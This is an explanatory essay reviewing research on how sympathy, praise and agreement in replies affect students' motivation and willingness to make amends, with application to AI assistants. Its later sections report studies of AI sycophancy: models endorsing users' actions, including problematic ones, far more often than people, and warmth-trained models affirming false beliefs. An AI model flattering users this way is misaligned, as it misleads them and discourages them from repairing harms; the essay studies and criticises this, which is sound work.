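In Study 1, 41 undergraduates imagined teaching a seventh-grader called Jennifer, who had scored 65% on the first test of the year. A single test is weak evidence of either her intelligence or how hard she worked, but those who leaned towards the fixed view put 42% of her result down to a lack of maths intelligence and the rest down to a lack of hard work. Those who leaned towards the growth view put 31% down to a lack of maths intelligence.

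Study 2 varied the belief by having 95 undergraduates read an article that presented maths intelligence as either mostly genetic or mostly the result of people's willingness to develop it. Readers of the genetic version were more willing to console the student, for instance by explaining that some people just aren't "math people" (3.7 against 2.6 on an eight-point scale). They were also slightly more willing to use tactics such as setting less homework (2.8 against 2.5). All four averages are below the middle of the scale, so even readers of the genetic version thought they probably wouldn't do these things.

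The participants in Study 3 were 41 doctoral students in maths, statistics and computer science, nearly all of whom had taught undergraduates. Those with a more fixed view of ability were more willing to tell a failing student that plenty of people struggle in the field but succeed in others, and to talk to him about dropping the class. They also expected less improvement on his next test.

Study 4 tested how students respond to this kind of comfort. Fifty-four students imagined getting 65% on the first test of a calculus course and then meeting their professor. In every version the professor understood their disappointment, called them "a talented student in general" and said "I really care, so let's stay in contact". The control feedback contained nothing else. The other two versions kept these statements and added to them:

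- **Comfort:** The professor said "it's just not the case that everyone is a 'math person'" and reminded the student how well they did in other subjects. The professor also promised to call on them less in class and to give them some easier tasks.
- **Strategy:** The professor told the student to change their study strategies and consider working with a tutor. The professor also promised to call on them more and to give them more challenging tasks.

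The students then rated how strongly the professor seemed to believe that maths ability was fixed, how much the professor expected of them and cared about their success in maths, and how much they felt encouraged and motivated to improve. They also predicted their final grade.

*Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck* (Bonilla, 2025) repeated the experiment with 54 Stanford undergraduates and a preregistered plan. The table shows the average ratings from both studies.

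| Rating | Experiment | Comfort | Control | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor thinks ability is fixed (1–6) | Original | 4.73 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| | Replication | 4.11 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| Professor's expectations and investment (1–7) | Original | 3.86 | 4.68 | 5.69 |
| | Replication | 3.58 | 5.49 | 5.58 |
| Student's own motivation (1–7) | Original | 3.33 | 4.45 | 5.26 |
| | Replication | 3.03 | 5.34 | 5.50 |

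(Bonilla's scores in the fixed-ability row are probably a quarter of a point too low in every group, because of how her code reverses one question. The gaps between groups are unaffected.)

The difference in motivation between the comfort and control groups works out to roughly d = 0.7 in the original and a very large 1.7 in the replication. Students also expected worse grades after comfort. Assuming the answer options are evenly spaced, expected grades in the original averaged about 71% after comfort, 78% after control feedback and 81% after strategy feedback. In the replication, the comfort group expected a grade about 13 points lower than the control group.

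The control group heard the same expressions of care as the comfort group but stayed more motivated, so the care can't explain the gap, as Rattan and colleagues point out. The cause must be something the comfort version added, most likely the low expectation, since students noticed it and rated the professor accordingly. In the replication, care alone did about as well as care with study advice.

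But the professors in both experiments always expressed care, so the experiments can't show whether caring raises or lowers motivation compared with a neutral reply. Sympathy alone could slightly reduce effort in all three groups, and this comparison wouldn't detect it.

The comfort version also combined words with actions, so students may have minded the easier tasks and the lack of questions in class more than the remark about "math people". An assistant can't ignore a student in class, but it can switch to easier problems, and sometimes it should, because a student who is missing the basics needs them.

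Finally, nobody in either experiment did any maths. The students imagined a professor and rated their feelings, and one of the two motivation questions asked how encouraged they felt by the feedback, which partly measures their opinion of the message. Bonilla copied this design closely, so her result makes it unlikely that the original finding was due to chance, but it adds no evidence about whether students would study less.

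### Praise for ability and praise for effort

Praise can cause a similar problem before anyone has failed. In experiments that Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck published in 1998, fifth-graders worked on moderately difficult pattern puzzles and heard that they had done well. *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution* reports that some children heard "You must be smart at these problems", others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and a control group heard only that they had got a really high score. All the children then tried a harder set and learned that they had done poorly.

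Children praised for being smart were more likely than those praised for hard work to blame the failure on low ability. They also enjoyed the puzzles less, gave up sooner and performed worse afterwards. This fits Weiner's account. Failure suggests low ability to a child who has learned to see success as a sign of being smart, whereas a child who credits success to work can try working harder. Both kinds of praise were friendly, so a study that recorded only whether feedback was "warm" would have missed the difference.

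The effect may be less reliable than people assume. Yue Li and Timothy Bates later used the same kind of procedure with Chinese schoolchildren and found little evidence that praise for intelligence did harm. Calling people able also doesn't always discourage them. In Rattan and colleagues' Study 4, every student heard that they were talented in general, including those who ended up most motivated. It seems reasonable to prefer praise for effort or strategy, but I don't expect one "you're clever" to make much difference.

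### Encouragement that raises expectations

Simple encouragement seems to have helped calculus students at two large American universities. Researchers randomly assigned class sections, with 657 students, to receive their exam scores alone or with a short comment. The comment ranged from "Great job!" for scores of about 90% or more to "Keep trying!" for scores below about 70%. After the first exam, students who got comments planned better study habits, such as keeping up with the reading and asking for help. After the second, they reported more confidence in their maths and a stronger sense of belonging in the class.

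This is close to comparing a warm reply with a neutral one, because both groups learned their scores and only one got a kind word. Students' reactions to "Great job!" and "Keep trying!" did not differ consistently, so the comments don't seem to have discouraged those who did badly. But "Keep trying!" is an instruction to persist, unlike sympathy alone. The researchers also reported better study plans only after the first exam and more confidence only after the second. Students with better plans or more confidence went on to get higher final grades, but this is a correlation, and the comments may not have raised anyone's grade.

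"Wise feedback" is a more deliberate attempt to raise expectations. The teacher criticises the work, explains that the criticism reflects high standards, and assures the student that they can meet them. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who offers comments "because I have high standards and I know you can meet them". Without an explanation like this, a student may take criticism to mean that the teacher thinks they are stupid. Teachers who worry about that sometimes soften their criticism or leave it out, so the student doesn't find out what to fix.

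Kalkstein and colleagues summarise laboratory and small field experiments in which wise feedback increased students' trust, motivation and academic success. The benefits were often greatest for students who face negative stereotypes about their group's ability. In earlier work by Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross, wise feedback worked better than criticism softened with praise. Kalkstein and colleagues have developed a training course in the method and are naturally enthusiastic about it. Larger trials might find smaller benefits.

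An assistant would need some basis for assuring a student of their ability. If it has seen only one message about a failed test, it doesn't know what the student can do. After going through the student's answers, it might find that most of the errors came from one misunderstanding. It can then say so, which gives the student a reason to believe the assurance.

### Phrases in an assistant's reply

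All of these experiments involved human teachers, many of them imaginary, so they don't show whether the same words would have the same effect coming from an AI. The table applies their findings to replies our statistics student might get.

| Phrase | What the student may infer | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, that's a disappointing result" | Probably little about their ability, unless it sounds like pity | Control feedback in Rattan and colleagues; the studies of pity |
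| "Not everyone is a statistics person" | They lack the ability and can't change that | Comfort feedback in Rattan and colleagues |
| "You're so good at your other subjects" | This subject is not one of their strengths | Part of the same comfort feedback, never tested alone |
| "Let's stick to some easier ones" | The assistant expects little of them, unless it explains what the easier problems are for | Part of the same comfort feedback, never tested alone |
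| "You're so smart, you'll be fine" | Another failure would mean they aren't smart | Mueller and Dweck's ability praise |
| "Let's find where it went wrong and work it out together" | They can correct the mistake | *Teacher communications and student interpretations* |
| "This answer needs work, and your last one shows you can do it" | The standard is high and within reach | Wise feedback |

"Don't be too hard on yourself" is harder to classify. A student who has studied for weeks might hear permission to rest, while one who already doubts their ability might hear that failing was the best they could do. How the student takes it probably depends on whether the next sentence encourages another attempt ("one test doesn't tell you much, and you can retake it in May") or discourages one ("some people just find statistics hard").

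Sympathy may reveal less when it comes from an AI. A teacher who has marked a student's work all year probably has an opinion of their ability, and pity could reveal it. A student can infer much less from the sympathy of an assistant that says sorry to everyone. But an explicit claim such as "not everyone is a statistics person" could still discourage a student who trusts the assistant's judgement, even if they put no weight on its sympathy. Researchers could test this by giving every student the same warm reply, adding that sentence for half of them, and counting how many practice problems each group attempts.

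## Relief that weakens the motive to act

A comforting reply might also reduce effort by making the student feel better. Someone who has failed a statistics test may be worried about the resit, angry about a question on a topic the course never covered, and guilty about snapping at a study partner. These feelings are unpleasant but useful, because worry might lead the student to revise, anger to query the mark with the teacher, and guilt to apologise. If an assistant's sympathy eases all three, the student feels less need to act even though the problems remain.

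Sympathy can weaken a student's motive to study only if it reduces the student's worry and that worry was what kept the student going. A student who revises every evening out of habit would revise just as much with less worry.

### Useful anger and useful calm

Much of the relevant research is about anger. *Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026) summarises evidence that anger has both good and bad effects. In one study it cites, angry people were more willing to confront and correct unfair situations. In others, angry people were less likely to consider someone else's point of view and quicker to see hostility in ambiguous behaviour. Employees whose supervisors were rude got angry and then broke important workplace rules, and employees who took their anger home slept badly and got less done the next day.

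Anger does push people to act, but not always in a way that helps them. Sending the teacher a furious email at midnight takes effort and probably makes a better mark less likely. A calmer student could work out which question was unfair, check the syllabus and write a short, polite message. Worry can also backfire, because a student who is frightened enough of statistics may avoid opening the book. If comfort mainly reduces anger and worry that get in the way like this, it should increase useful effort.

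Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. Li and Shih cite a 2024 experiment by Jeon and Park in which young children persisted longer on a frustrating task after feedback that validated their feelings than after feedback that dismissed them. But having your feelings dismissed is discouraging, so the children might have persisted just as long after neutral feedback as after validation. The same limitation applies to an earlier study in which adults doing a stressful task had lower heart rates and felt less bad after validating responses than after invalidating ones.

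The strength of the feeling probably matters too. Calming a student who is too panicked to read a question seems likely to help, but it could do harm if the student is just worried enough to start revising. None of these studies tested that.

### A chatbot that calmed angry workers

Li and Shih ran an experiment with 1,208 full-time workers in the United States. The participants described something at work that had made them angry, rated their anger from 1 to 7, and exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot used cognitive reappraisal, which means helping someone reinterpret an event so that they feel differently about it. In half of the groups, it also named the person's emotion, said it was legitimate and claimed to share it. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was a human expert called Emily Carter.

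Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points with validation and 0.92 without it. The difference is small (about d = 0.19), and its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half a point. Anger fell more among people who thought they were talking to Emily Carter (1.49 points with validation and 1.24 without).

UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger*, the university's summary of the research, describes the validating chatbot as an effective tool for de-escalating workplace tension. But the experiment measured only how participants felt and what they thought of the chatbot immediately after the conversation. The researchers did not ask whether participants intended to raise the problem with their colleague or manager, or follow up to see whether they had. Some may have later sorted things out calmly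 and others may have let a real grievance drop, but the experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes.

The closest thing to a measure of motivation was a questionnaire on positive mood, which included how "determined" and "active" people felt. Positive mood rose very slightly after the conversation, from 4.25 to 4.35 out of 7, and the change did not differ reliably between groups. There is no sign that validation left people listless, but someone can feel determined in general and still have given up on a particular dispute.

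The reappraisal might have affected people's willingness to act more than the validation did. The chatbot's instructions gave the example of suggesting that an annoying colleague "might be dealing with personal issues" and need support. This suggestion is kind and sometimes true, but it also gives the user a reason to do nothing, which would be a mistake if the colleague had been taking credit for the user's work for a year. A chatbot could make the same suggestion without warmth. Every group in the experiment received reappraisal, so the results cannot show whether it makes people less likely to act. The experiment also had no group that only waited, so it cannot rule out that some of the anger would have faded anyway.

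The validation included claims of shared feeling as well as sympathy. One example phrase was "I feel concerned too", and another had the chatbot say that it remembered feeling the same way. These claims are close to solidarity language, so the extra 0.26 points can't be credited to sympathy alone. Only 62% of people in the validation groups recognised that their partner had been validating their emotions, so the effect might have been larger if the validation had been more noticeable.

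### Relief and recovery

Sympathy from another person does not always lower distress. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, distinguished relief (feeling better temporarily) from recovery (finding the event itself less upsetting). They showed 89 people a short film about child prostitution, cruelty at livestock markets and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling who had been told how to respond.

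Some listeners showed empathy and others stayed detached. In each group, half the listeners also offered a more hopeful way of seeing the film, and the other half gave no opinions. Participants watched the film again two days later. The table shows how upset they said it made them, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Listener | After the conversation | Two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 |
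| Empathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 |

Reframing lowered distress by about d = 0.5 at first and 0.6 two days later. Empathy made people slightly more upset right after the conversation and had no reliable effect by the second viewing. Nils and Rimé also describe a 2004 experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues with a similar result. People who discussed an upsetting film with someone who challenged their view of it recovered better than people who didn't talk at all, but people who talked to a supportive listener did not.

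Yet participants felt closer to an empathic listener and less lonely after the conversation. Two days later, they also tended to rate the conversation as more helpful, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. The rating included whether the conversation had changed their perspective and reduced their negative feelings, but empathy had done neither by the study's other measures.

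This is a problem for the simplest version of the mechanism, in which comfort removes the bad feeling and, with it, the motive to act. If comfort leaves the feeling in place, the motive should survive too. But people may decide what to do next based on whether they think a conversation helped. A student who believes the talk dealt with the problem might do nothing more about it, which is the conversational sufficiency mentioned earlier.

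The two experiments also had different results when sympathy was added to reframing. It lowered anger a little further in Li and Shih's study, but Nils and Rimé's participants were more upset when their listener offered both. The effect may depend on the event, since a film about atrocities is different from an argument at work. Describing such a film to a close friend who has been told to show no empathy must also be odd, and that could have affected the comparison in ways that wouldn't apply to a neutral chatbot. With about 22 people in each group, chance could also explain some of the difference.

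Recovery could weaken the motive to act more than relief does. The listeners who reframed the film pointed out that such pictures had already helped to toughen laws on sex tourism and close the livestock markets. They also reminded participants of the good things people do. Participants who heard this had a more positive view of human nature afterwards and a somewhat stronger belief that the world is just. This probably made them happier, but people who believe a problem is already being solved have less reason to give money or time to solving it. The researchers did not ask whether participants wanted to act against child prostitution or animal cruelty. Similarly, telling the student who failed the test that "one test hardly matters in the long run" might comfort them for longer than "I'm sorry" and also give them a better excuse not to revise.

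### Intentions that someone has noticed

Conversations about a setback often end with a plan. The student might tell the assistant that they'll redo every question by Sunday, and the assistant might answer, "That's a great plan." *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) suggested that this kind of acknowledgement can make people less likely to carry out the plan.

Their explanation concerns identity goals, such as becoming a lawyer or a good parent. People who care about such a goal feel incomplete when they lack signs of having reached it, and this drives them to work toward it. If someone else notices that an aspiring lawyer intends to do what lawyers do, the aspiring lawyer already feels a bit more like one, so the work seems less necessary.

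In Study 1, 49 psychology students wrote down two things they intended to do for their studies in the coming week. The experimenter either read these intentions or told the students that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions had been read reported acting on them on an average of 1.9 days, compared with 2.7 days for the others (d = 0.60).

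Studies 2 and 3 measured behaviour directly. In Study 2, law students who intended to make the most of educational opportunities had 45 minutes to work on legal cases, plus time to finish the last one. On average, they worked for 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had looked at their stated intention and 45.7 minutes if not. This four-minute difference is a large standardised effect (d = 1.10), mainly because working times varied little between students.

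In Study 3, students who wanted to be clinical psychologists watched a therapy video for 29.5 minutes if the experimenter had noticed their intention to watch such videos, and 34.2 minutes otherwise. The difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. It was much larger among students with a strong commitment to clinical psychology (28 minutes against 39), but that comparison included only 13 people. Students with other career plans showed no difference. Study 4 found that law students felt more like jurists after telling a group what they intended to do to advance their careers.

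The experiments by Gollwitzer and colleagues did not vary warmth. The experimenter only read the page or checked an answer, without praising anyone. The researchers also doubted that an emotion such as pride could explain a difference that lasted a week. If they are right, an assistant that replies "Noted" could reduce a user's effort as much as one that replies "That's a great plan", and making the assistant colder would not help.

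The effect is uncertain because the samples were small and direct replications are hard to find. In *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* (2025), Mirjam Glessmer, who blogs about oceanography and teaching, looked for follow-up research and concluded that there was no clear answer yet. The closest support she found was a 2019 study of environmental behaviour. People who saw themselves as green generally had stronger intentions to act green, but this link disappeared among those who had already done a lot and whose values had majority support. This fits the theory, but the study found a correlation with intentions and did not test whether acknowledgement reduces work.

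*When goals are known* (2020), by contrast, reports four studies in which people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they had made it known to someone they saw as having higher status, apparently because they cared how this person would judge them. According to Ohio State News' *Share your goals* (2019), neither telling someone of lower status nor keeping the goal private helped. The article presents the results as contradicting the 2009 paper, but the studies are not a replication, because the 2009 effect was specific to identity goals. Our student probably wants to pass statistics, not become a statistician, so there is little reason to expect that acknowledging their plan would do harm.

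### Friendly contact and allies

Some of the best evidence that friendliness can reduce pressure for change comes from research on inequality between social groups. In 2009 Tamar Saguy and colleagues created groups in a laboratory and gave one group the power to divide course credits between itself and another. Before the division, the groups talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the powerless groups paid less attention to the inequality after talking about what they had in common, and expected a fairer share of the credits. But the powerful groups favoured themselves just as much after either conversation.

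Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arabs in Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer and to support social change less. This suggests that the laboratory finding may have some parallel in real life, though the survey can't show that the friendships caused these attitudes.

The effect of friendly contact can depend on what the person from the advantaged group says about the inequality. In a 2013 study by Julia Becker and colleagues, contact made disadvantaged people less willing to take collective action when that person called the inequality legitimate or left their opinion unclear, but not when the person called it unjust.

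The case where the person left their opinion unclear is especially relevant to comforting replies. Someone can reduce the pressure for change without defending the unfairness, by being pleasant and not taking a position on it. A reply can express solidarity by soothing the person or by naming the problem. "I'm on your side, so try not to let that mark get to you" is meant to soothe. "I'm on your side, and if the course never covered that topic, you should ask for the question to be re-marked" is about as friendly, but it keeps the student's attention on what is wrong.

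Applying this to AI is an inference. The people in these studies were deciding whether to press for a fairer deal between groups, and friendly contact seems to have made them less likely to do so, partly because they came to trust the other group. A chatbot's kindness gives a student no similar reason to trust the exam board more. Naming the problem also risks sycophancy because the assistant has heard only the student's side, which is why the second reply uses "if". The problem will often be less flattering to the student than an unfair question. For example, they may still be unable to do conditional probability.

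### Comfort that gives permission to stop

Real conversations with AI include both kinds of reply. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) collected diary entries and 75 chat transcripts from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. One participant, under the pseudonym Tulip, told the AI that they perhaps felt guilty for resting because they might feel behind at times. The AI replied that it felt that too and that Tulip wasn't behind. It also said that "resting isn't falling behind" and that "Rest isn't laziness".

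When the AI said it felt the same guilt, it was using solidarity language. Its advice about rest is reasonable, and people who are worn out often need to hear it. But it also told Tulip that they weren't behind on their work, when Tulip had only described a feeling. If Tulip had two overdue essays, the guilt was a fair warning, and the reply gave them a reason to ignore it. The AI could have kept the sympathy and the advice, and also asked whether Tulip was behind on anything and when it was due.

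Permission to stop is harmless when the work is finished. Another participant, Leigh, had submitted a research proposal in very difficult circumstances and felt bad about its quality. The AI praised Leigh's persistence and said, "Now, your job is to catch your breath." Leigh had little left to do that evening, but the same advice would have been bad the night before the deadline.

Other replies pushed people towards action. One AI told a user to "Either take control or stay stuck". A participant called Fighting used a method the AI had suggested for talking to their partner, and wrote that the situation improved. Nearly all the participants reported that difficult feelings gave way to better ones during or after conversations, including calm, relief and motivation to resolve their problems. This fits the view that comfort helps people act. But Volpato and colleagues were studying trust and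 did not track what people did afterwards, and their participants used AI for support every week, so they presumably already found it helpful.

Many participants also valued the AI because they felt safe from judgement, and one said that it "can't form opinions about you". Feeling safe probably makes it easier to admit to failing a test. It may also make it easier to abandon the plan made afterwards, if *When goals are known* is right that people stick to goals partly because they care what the listener will think of them.

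## Agreement that removes the reason to make amends

After the failed test, our student snapped at a study partner who had only asked how it went. Suppose they tell an assistant about it and it answers, "You did nothing wrong. Anyone would have reacted like that." If the student believes this, they'll see nothing to apologise for. They might never message the partner, and they wouldn't feel they were avoiding anything.

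Agreement lowers effort by changing people's judgement of their own conduct. A student who only gets comfort may still think they owe an apology, but feel less pressure to make it. If they are told they were right, they might not apologise even if they stay upset or get angrier with the partner. Researchers can look for this change by asking people how far they think they were in the right.

People sometimes blame themselves for things that weren't their fault, so fewer apologies aren't always a loss. They are a problem when the assistant is only being sycophantic.

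### How often AI takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, describes the method. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, along with seven open-weight models, and the researchers tested them between March and August 2025 on three sets of text:

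- **Advice questions.** There were 3,027 of these, each with an answer from an advice columnist or a Reddit user. The human answers endorsed what the person had done in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 47% higher.
- **Reddit disputes.** In 2,000 posts from the forum r/AmITheAsshole, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.
- **Problematic actions.** These were more than 6,000 sentences from an advice forum that mentioned things like deception or self-harm. The models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

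In one of the disputes, the poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins. The top human comment pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

"49% more often" could mean a relative increase of 49% over the human rate or an increase of 49 percentage points. The preprint charts each model's difference from the 39% human baseline, which suggests percentage points. If so, the models endorsed the user's action in well over 80% of the answers that took a clear side.

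That last condition matters, because many answers didn't take one. The researchers calculated:

endorsement rate = answers that endorse the action / (answers that endorse it + answers that reject it)

The researchers excluded answers that were neutral or only implied approval, because human checkers couldn't reliably tell the two apart. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. They also tried several ways of counting the excluded answers, and the models still endorsed actions much more often than people did.

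### Experiments on willingness to apologise

The Science article reports that in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total, even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The preprint covers two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, and some of its detailed figures may differ from the final ones. Science issued a correction to the article on 10 April 2026.

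In the first of these two experiments, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute, such as one over household chores or with extended family. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant read an AI reply that said either "You are not in the wrong" or "You are in the wrong" and gave reasons.

In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past, which had to be very similar to one of four situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

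Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated three statements about repair: that they should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The table compares people who had the agreeing AI with people who had the disagreeing one. The first two rows are on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
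|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |
| Quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Would use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The live-chat differences, estimated from the confidence intervals, are roughly d = 0.6 for feeling in the right and d = 0.26 for willingness to repair. People had much firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. The effects did not differ reliably by age, personality or attitude to AI.

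The main weakness of these two experiments is that the comparison AI told people they were in the wrong, so some of the gap could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. An assistant that took no side might have produced results close to either group's. (A three-week study of sycophantic AI and relationships did include a neutral assistant.) Still, when the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic AI did. The comparison is probably best read as one between the AI people were already using in 2025 and a critical one.

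The AI's verdict may not be the only reason people became less willing to apologise. In the live chats, the agreeing AI mentioned the other person less often, and fewer than 10% of its messages raised how that person might see things. The disagreeing AI did so far more often. Perhaps people were also less willing because the agreeing AI rarely reminded them of the person they had hurt. An assistant could fix that without ruling on who was right, by asking the student how the study partner probably felt.

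Comfort could also have played a part, since hearing that you were right is a relief. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Andrew Hafenbrack and colleagues found that mindfulness meditation reduced both guilt and the wish to make amends, even though meditating doesn't involve being told you were right. The preprint does not report how guilty participants felt, so the effect of relief can't be separated from that of the change in judgement.

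### The same verdict in a friendlier tone

The experiment with imagined disputes also varied tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend, adding phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you" while keeping the content the same. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong, in either this friendly style or a more machine-like one.

Cheng and colleagues found that the AI's endorsement of the user changed people's judgements of the dispute by a large amount, while a friendlier style did not affect them. A curt reply that endorsed the user reduced willingness to apologise about as much as a friendly one, which is evidence against the claim that warmth itself lowers effort. Describing the cause as the AI's "support" could therefore mislead readers, because the word can suggest a kind tone as well as agreement about who was right.

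The test can't rule out a small effect of tone, because about 400 people read each style, which is too few to reliably detect a difference much below d = 0.2. Participants were also imagining someone else's dispute, so they had few feelings for the AI to soothe. Every reply gave a verdict, so the experiment didn't test a warm reply that takes no side, such as "I'm sorry you two fell out."

Tone did change what people thought of the AI. With machine-like replies, people's willingness to return was 0.83 points higher for the agreeing AI than for the disagreeing one. With friendly replies, the preprint's regression implies a gap of only about 0.26 points. The agreeing AI's advantage in moral trust, meaning how far people saw it as honest and well-meaning, was 0.61 points with machine-like replies and about zero with friendly ones. Tone's effect on the gap in willingness to return only just reached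 statistical significance, but the results suggest that friendliness helps people tolerate being told they were wrong. If so, a warm assistant that disagrees might lead to more apologies than a cold one that disagrees, because people would keep talking to it.

### Training a model to be warm

Experimenters can hold the verdict fixed while they change the tone, but companies that make an assistant warmer may change its verdicts by accident. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature, tested this as follows:

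1. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to be warmer, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy.
3. The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, which means that they trained existing models further on these examples. The models were Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.
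4. They asked the original and the warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. A summary page of the same title from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models correctly answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might explain how fascinating the idea is.

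The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. This changed how much worse the warm models were than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the AI | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
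| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference. In the article's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy, followed by "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The abstract reports an overall increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in the table are a better guide to the typical increase.

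The result for sadness is the most relevant to making amends, because people who have just fallen out with a friend are often sad. It comes from factual questions, such as the shape of the Earth, which are very different from questions about who should apologise. But Ibrahim and colleagues also found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

The rewritten replies used to train the warm models expressed more empathy, but they also contained more validating language and more words like "we" that express solidarity. Validation can come close to agreement, so an experiment that trained models on sympathy alone might find a smaller effect.

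The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together, because people often soften the truth to be kind. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warm answers over correct ones while helping to train the original models.

### Warmth or the extra training

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the examples contain. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained some of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, did this with Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, and the later Nature article added GPT-4o. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.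 They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

That is good evidence that the conversations themselves weren't the cause. But the cold replies were also more direct than the warm ones, and training a model to be direct could protect its accuracy.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison with unrewritten replies. They trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 15,870 conversations of the same kind. The plain replies did about as much harm as the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either set. Its score on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, fell from 50% to 34% with plain replies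 and to 42% with warm ones.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the lost accuracy was the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not warmth. This seriously challenges the claim about accuracy, but there are reasons not to treat it as a refutation. They used almost ten times as many conversations as the Nature study, and their models were much smaller than most of the models in that study. Small models may be easier to damage. Their explanation also doesn't show why the cold models in the Nature study stayed accurate after training on the same conversations as the warm ones.

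Their results are even less informative about agreement. On their sycophancy test, the Llama model avoided the sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time before any extra training, which left little room for the test to detect an increase in sycophancy.

Another of their experiments suggests that uniform warmth does reduce honesty. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the test questions more closely. One version was warm throughout, and the other varied its tone to suit the topic, such as being direct about maths and firm when a user was wrong. Accuracy mostly held up in both, but honesty fell in all three uniformly warm models, and each scored lower on honesty than its varied-tone counterpart (27% against 42% for Llama, 22% against 51% for Qwen and 55% against 62% for DeepSeek). Some of the varied version's advantage may come from its training on firm replies to mistaken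 users.

Even if warmth caused the whole increase in agreement that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, the average effect on apologies would probably be small. Suppose a warm assistant wrongly takes the user's side in 11 more conversations out of every 100, and each time this lowers the user's willingness to make amends by half a point, as in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The average would fall by about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which very few trials could detect. This estimate is crude because it applies a result about factual questions to personal disputes. The whole drop would also come from the 11 people given the wrong verdict, who would each be half a point less willing to make amends.

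### Whether the two can come apart

A model's internal activity can be described with vectors, and researchers can look for a direction that corresponds to warmth and another that corresponds to giving in. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the angle θ between a direction for warmth and one for complying with harmful requests. If training pushes a model some distance along the warmth direction, it also moves along the compliance direction:

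shift towards compliance = shift towards warmth × cos θ

An increase in warmth brings an equal increase in compliance when the two directions coincide (cos θ = 1) and no increase when they are at right angles (cos θ = 0). The overlap was large in Llama-8B but already low in the Mistral and Qwen models, so it doesn't seem to be a fixed feature of language models. One training method made all the models warmer and safer. But obeying a harmful request is different from telling someone they were right in an argument, so the angles may not be the same.

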